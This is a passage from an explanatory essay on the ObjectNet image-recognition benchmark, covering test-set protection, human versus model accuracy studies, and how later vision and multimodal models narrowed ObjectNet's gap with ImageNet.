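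It is unclear whether the ObjectNet team ever objected. The direct harm is probably modest, because these researchers were comparing methods of adaptation and did not present their results as ordinary ObjectNet scores. The harm would be greater if someone reused one of the adapted networks and tested it on ObjectNet without knowing its history. Still, a whole line of research overlooked the ban for years, so the ban gives little assurance that others aren't training on ObjectNet without publishing it.

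### Other ways to protect a test set

In 2022, Mayo and colleagues hoped ObjectNet would encourage other groups to collect datasets solely for testing and forbid training on them, so that the field could measure its progress more reliably. Benchmark builders have other options, some cheaper and some stricter.

Some text benchmarks include a unique string of characters in each file, a rough equivalent of the red border. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. The string is very easy to add. Like the border, it depends on developers' cooperation, and it is lost when someone copies the questions without it.

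Hiding the test set is much stricter. In the ObjectNet Challenge, a public contest, entrants submitted their models and never received the test data. Under ObjectNet's instructions, they were to pack the model and its code into a Docker image, a self-contained bundle that runs on any machine, and test it locally before submitting it. IBM then ran each model on its own servers, reported the accuracy to the entrants and updated a public ranking. IBM suggested that the same arrangement would suit data that can't be shared for legal or privacy reasons.

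Hiding the test images prevents entrants from training on them, whereas the licence can only forbid it. Entrants who may submit often can still use their scores to choose between models. Hiding the images also means that the organisers must pay for the computing and run strangers' code, and that outsiders can't examine them. Borji found wrong labels in ObjectNet by going through the pictures himself, which he could not have done with a hidden test set.

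Sony AI chose a licence much like ObjectNet's, but with more control over who gets the data. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in 2025, holds 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who agreed to take part, and is used to test whether vision models work equally well for different groups. Sony AI's *data card* restricts the dataset to evaluation, for research or commercial purposes, with an exception for training methods that detect or reduce bias. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), users must open an account and accept the terms, and may not pass the images on. Sony records who downloads the images and for what purpose, but does not track what people do with them afterwards, so it has no routine way of discovering a breach.

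Much of this control exists to protect the people in the photographs. If someone withdraws consent, Sony issues a new version without their pictures and tells every user to delete the old one, so scores from different versions may not be strictly comparable. FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the work of 25 staff. That comes to more than $70 an image, compared with about 50 cents in workers' pay for each photograph that ObjectNet kept. FHIBE's figure also covers consent and detailed annotation.

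FHIBE's exception makes it more useful than a dataset with a total ban, because researchers can use it to correct the faults it reveals. But once they have trained a correction on FHIBE, they need other photographs to test whether it works.

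## What the results imply for claims of human-level performance

A claim that a model recognises objects at "human level" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the model and people have the same average accuracy on one benchmark. A stronger claim is that the model copes as well as people do when conditions change, for example when plates appear in a bedroom instead of a kitchen. The claim can also mean that the model does as well as people on images that people find hard.

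A model can match people's accuracy on a benchmark without matching their ability to recognize objects. A rule that tells plates from pillows by the room they are in might match people on the original photographs, but it would not if the objects were placed in random rooms. A model could also match people on a benchmark of mostly easy images and still fail on most of the hard ones.

### The 95% figure

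Barbu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people scored around 95% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-152 scored 29% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. They concluded that classifiers do not seem to use the same general features as people. They did not dispute any particular claim of human-level performance, but their results imply that if a classifier matches people on ImageNet and falls far behind them on ObjectNet, it matches them only on photographs with ImageNet's biases.

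The human side of this comparison is weak. Barbu and colleagues call the 95% preliminary, and it comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. Someone who answers "table, lamp, plate" to a picture labelled "plate" is right, whereas a classifier's top-1 score depends on a single label. The easier question probably doesn't explain a difference of more than 60 points, since classifiers' accuracy fell about as much with five guesses as with one. But it makes 95% a poor target for models that come close to it. Barbu and colleagues also gave no score for the same annotators on ImageNet, so the 95% doesn't measure how much human accuracy falls when the biases are removed.

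They also argued that safety-critical uses of these classifiers were "suspect", because ordinary changes in how someone photographs an object were enough to make them fail. This argument doesn't depend on the 95% figure, since a classifier that misses most household objects is unfit for many purposes however well people do. But single photographs of household objects are weak evidence about safety-critical uses in general. ObjectNet has no cars or pedestrians, and a developer may train on images from the place where the system will work. The results do imply that a high ImageNet score is not evidence of safety, and that developers need to test under the conditions of use.

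### How briefly people can see an image and still name the object

In 2023 the MIT group published a much larger experiment on people. Mayo and colleagues, including Barbu, took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 classes of household objects chosen to be easy to tell apart. They cropped each image to a square around the object.

The experiment used 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers. In each trial a worker saw a cross for half a second and then the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed to interrupt further visual processing. The worker then had unlimited time to pick one of the 50 class names, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody was meant to see the same image twice. The team dropped 229 images, mostly for bad labels, bad crops or repeat viewings,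 which left 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images.

The minimum viewing time (MVT) of an image is the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly. It is a rough measure for a single image. If 60% of all people could name an object after 50 milliseconds, a group of seven would still lack a correct majority 29% of the time. Averages over thousands of images vary much less.

The team repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the images and a fast monitor. When shown an image for 10 seconds, these people were almost always right, scoring about 10 points higher than the online workers, who were probably more distracted. At 17 milliseconds they did half as well as the online workers, probably because many home monitors show an image for longer than intended.

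Most images were easy. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of benchmark performance comes from images that people recognise after a brief flash. A preliminary test on 340 images from MS COCO found a similar pattern. An average score is therefore a poor measure of performance on hard images. If 88 of every 100 images are easy, a model that raises its accuracy on the hard ones from 30% to 60% gains only 3.6 points overall.

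### People do about equally well on both datasets

Mayo and colleagues found almost no gap between people's accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, for easy or for hard images. This is partly because they had sorted the images by how well people recognised them, so accuracy within each group was bound to be similar for the two datasets. The datasets also contain very similar proportions of easy and hard images, which is better evidence that the gap is small. But this comparison somewhat favours ObjectNet, because the team used all 50 ImageNet validation images in each class and only those ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear.

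With that reservation, the result strengthens the case Barbu and colleagues made with the seven annotators. People have little trouble with random rooms, poses and viewpoints, so harder pictures alone don't explain the classifiers' drop in performance.

It also shows a limit of the 2019 remedy. ObjectNet's controls stop a model from using the room to guess the object, but they do not supply images that people find hard. ObjectNet can test whether a model copes with changed conditions, but it is much less useful for testing whether the model matches people at the limits of their sight.

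Dataset collectors also cannot easily control for difficulty. The hard images tended to have poor lighting, blur, obstructions or unusual objects, but Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing time and existing human annotations of properties such as pose and lighting in ImageNet. They recommend measuring difficulty directly by showing a few hundred images from a new dataset to online workers, which costs hundreds of dollars. They also warn that labelling by quick consensus, the method used for ImageNet, tends to discard hard images.

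### Models on easy and hard images

The team tested dozens of models on the same crops. The table gives top-1 accuracy for six of them. "Easy" images are those most workers recognised at 17 milliseconds, and "hard" images are those they needed 10 seconds to recognise. ViT-L/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches.

| Model | ImageNet, easy | ObjectNet, easy | Gap | ImageNet, hard | ObjectNet, hard | Gap |
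|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 76.1 | 18.3 | 49.0 | 20.6 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 14.1 | 64.7 | 27.0 | 37.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 | 85.5 | 8.3 | 72.7 | 30.7 | 42.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 2.2 | 80.7 | 44.9 | 35.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 92.5 | 78.6 | 13.9 | 34.5 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 0.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 2.2 |

ResNet-152 scored 42 points lower on ObjectNet images than on ImageNet images that needed the same viewing time. Cropping did not prevent this drop, although Borji had found that it helped classifiers on ObjectNet.

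Mayo and colleagues conclude that most families of models improve on easy images as they grow, but hardly at all on hard ones. This is true of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy, but misleading about accuracy itself. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy on hard ObjectNet images rose by 10 points, slightly more than on easy ones. The gap on hard images widened because accuracy on hard ImageNet images rose by 24 points.

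They single out CLIP as the family that comes closest to the human pattern. The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores must be interpreted carefully here too, because they fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet images of the 50 classes, which would have raised the others' ImageNet scores. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 did no better on ObjectNet than the ordinary ResNet-50, and had a small gap on hard images only because it did so badly on the hard ImageNet images.

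The largest CLIP models were an exception. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 70% of the hard ObjectNet images, compared with 45% for ViT-L/16, a network of similar size and design. CLIP ViT-L/14 still fell well short of the people in the laboratory, who were nearly perfect on even the hardest images. The human sample was small, however, with only three people seeing each of the 200 images at each duration.

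### What became of the 2019 forecasts

Barbu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the performance gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet showed no sign of closing. They expected the benefits of more data to level off, and suggested that the next large improvement might come from bigger changes to network design that directly address viewpoint, rotation and background.

By 2022 the group had partly changed its view. Mayo and colleagues wrote in *Growing ObjectNet* that CLIP and LiT, which both learn to match images with text, had made "significant advances" in reducing the drop. They added that much of the dataset remained unsolved, especially the classes that ImageNet lacks.

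Later models have scored much higher. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a Meta model that scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes that overlap with it. This was zero-shot classification, in which a model matches each image to written class names without training on that dataset's labels. The paper also lists ObjectNet scores of 88.0% for Google's largest SigLIP 2 model and 87.6% for LiT-22B, a much larger relative of LiT.

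Meta's model scored higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this does not mean that the gap has reversed, because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet figure only 113. Still, even if the model were perfect on those 113 classes in ImageNet, its gap would be under 12 points, so the forecast that the gap would persist was wrong.

The 113-class version also flatters models. Developers have spent years improving scores on ImageNet's classes, and Bolya and colleagues point out that this version rewards doing well on them over recognising objects in general. A shorter list of classes also leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. On all 313 classes their model scored 79.0%. The overlap classes make up 18,574 of the 50,000 images, so if the model kept its 88.2% on them with the longer list, its accuracy *x* on the other 200 classes satisfies

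0.79 = 0.371 × 0.882 + 0.629*x*,

which gives about 74%. The longer list probably cost it some correct answers on the overlap classes, in which case it did a little better than that on the rest.

The gaps of 7 and 16 points between the human 95% and the models' 88.2% and 79.0% don't show how far models fall short of people, because the annotators answered a different question. The 2019 paper also doesn't report how many images they saw or from which classes. Some of ObjectNet's labels are wrong or hard to tell apart, which limits the score of any model that must give exactly the listed name. The 2023 experiment doesn't settle how models compare with people either, because it used cropped images and only 50 classes. A fair comparison would give people and models the same photographs and the same 313 names.

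Bolya and colleagues at Meta also used ObjectNet while developing their model. They judged each change to their training method partly by the average score on six benchmarks, including ObjectNet. One change, which included randomly cropping, flipping and brightening the training images, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. The licence allows this use, but ObjectNet was no longer the unfamiliar test it had been for the classifiers of 2019.

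### What closed the gap

New network designs seem to have contributed little. CLIP's networks have no special components for handling viewpoint, rotation or background, and ViT-L/16 did far worse than CLIP's similar network on hard ObjectNet images. Bolya and colleagues changed their network's design, but two of these changes added only 0.9 points each to the average over the six benchmarks.

Model size mattered more. The part of Meta's model that processes images comes in versions with 0.1, 0.3 and 1.9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with the smallest version to 88.2% with the largest on ObjectNet, and from 78.4% to 85.4% on ImageNet. The larger versions also receive more detailed images, so the number of parameters may not explain all of the improvement.

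The training data probably mattered most, and there are two very different ways it could have helped. Web-scale collections might teach a model to recognise objects in general, or they might just contain pictures very like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility. They trained a small CLIP model on about 200 million LAION images together with ImageNet's training set. Then they removed every LAION image *x* for which some ObjectNet image *t* satisfied

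*s*(*t*, *x*) > max *s*(*t*, *y*), taken over all ImageNet training images *y*.

Here *s* is the similarity of two images measured by another CLIP model, and it reflects both subject and style. The remaining data were no closer to any ObjectNet image than ImageNet is. The team retrained the model from scratch, and its accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.0% to 43.7%.

Near matches to the test images therefore do not explain CLIP's success on ObjectNet. However, the procedure removed only 266,025 images, about 0.1% of the total, because LAION is not noticeably closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet is. The model still trained on every LAION image that was slightly less similar to the test images than those removed, including any pictures of untidy bedrooms or toppled chairs.

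Research on drawings suggests that training on photographs of objects in unusual places and poses could help a model on ObjectNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP did much worse on drawings and other renditions when its training set contained only natural images. Removing near matches to the test images had lowered its performance much less. A comparable test for ObjectNet would have to remove all photographs of objects in unusual places and poses from the training set, and it is hard to say which photographs count as unusual.

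Two other results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues support Barbu's original complaint about ImageNet. Adding ImageNet's training images to LAION raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell slightly, from 44.8% to 44.0%. Halving LAION by removing duplicates and very similar images did not lower the ObjectNet score, which suggests that the variety of training images matters more than their number. This fits Shirali and Hardt's finding that LAION's images are more varied than ImageNet's.

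### Tests of newer multimodal models

Current multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, have also been tested under changed conditions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the images in two question-answering benchmarks in 133 ways and tested 11 models with downloadable weights. On the more visual benchmark, a strong change in brightness lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild distortion like frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. The worst alterations lowered scores by up to 34 points.

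Turning the picture upside down lowered performance more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their strongest. ObjectNet's rotations also lowered performance, but this test turns the whole scene, including any writing, and can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, tested some of the strongest commercial models on 24 kinds of computer-generated visual puzzle, such as mazes, overlapping symbols and folded paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 92.6% on the standard puzzles and 80.6% on an "out-of-distribution" set. On the six kinds used in the paper's main experiments, it scored 82.2% and 71.4% respectively.

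"Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the puzzles Han and colleagues used to train their own models. They did not train GPT-6 Astra on either set, so for this model the label mostly means larger puzzles, new rules or a new visual style. People would presumably also do worse on a bigger maze, but the results include no human scores.

The drop was also uneven. On puzzles that require completing a matrix by logical rules, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, which accounts for more than a quarter of its average loss. Its score did not fall on eight of the 24 kinds of puzzle. Each set has only 60 puzzles of each kind, so small differences could easily be chance, but a 77-point drop is far too large to be.
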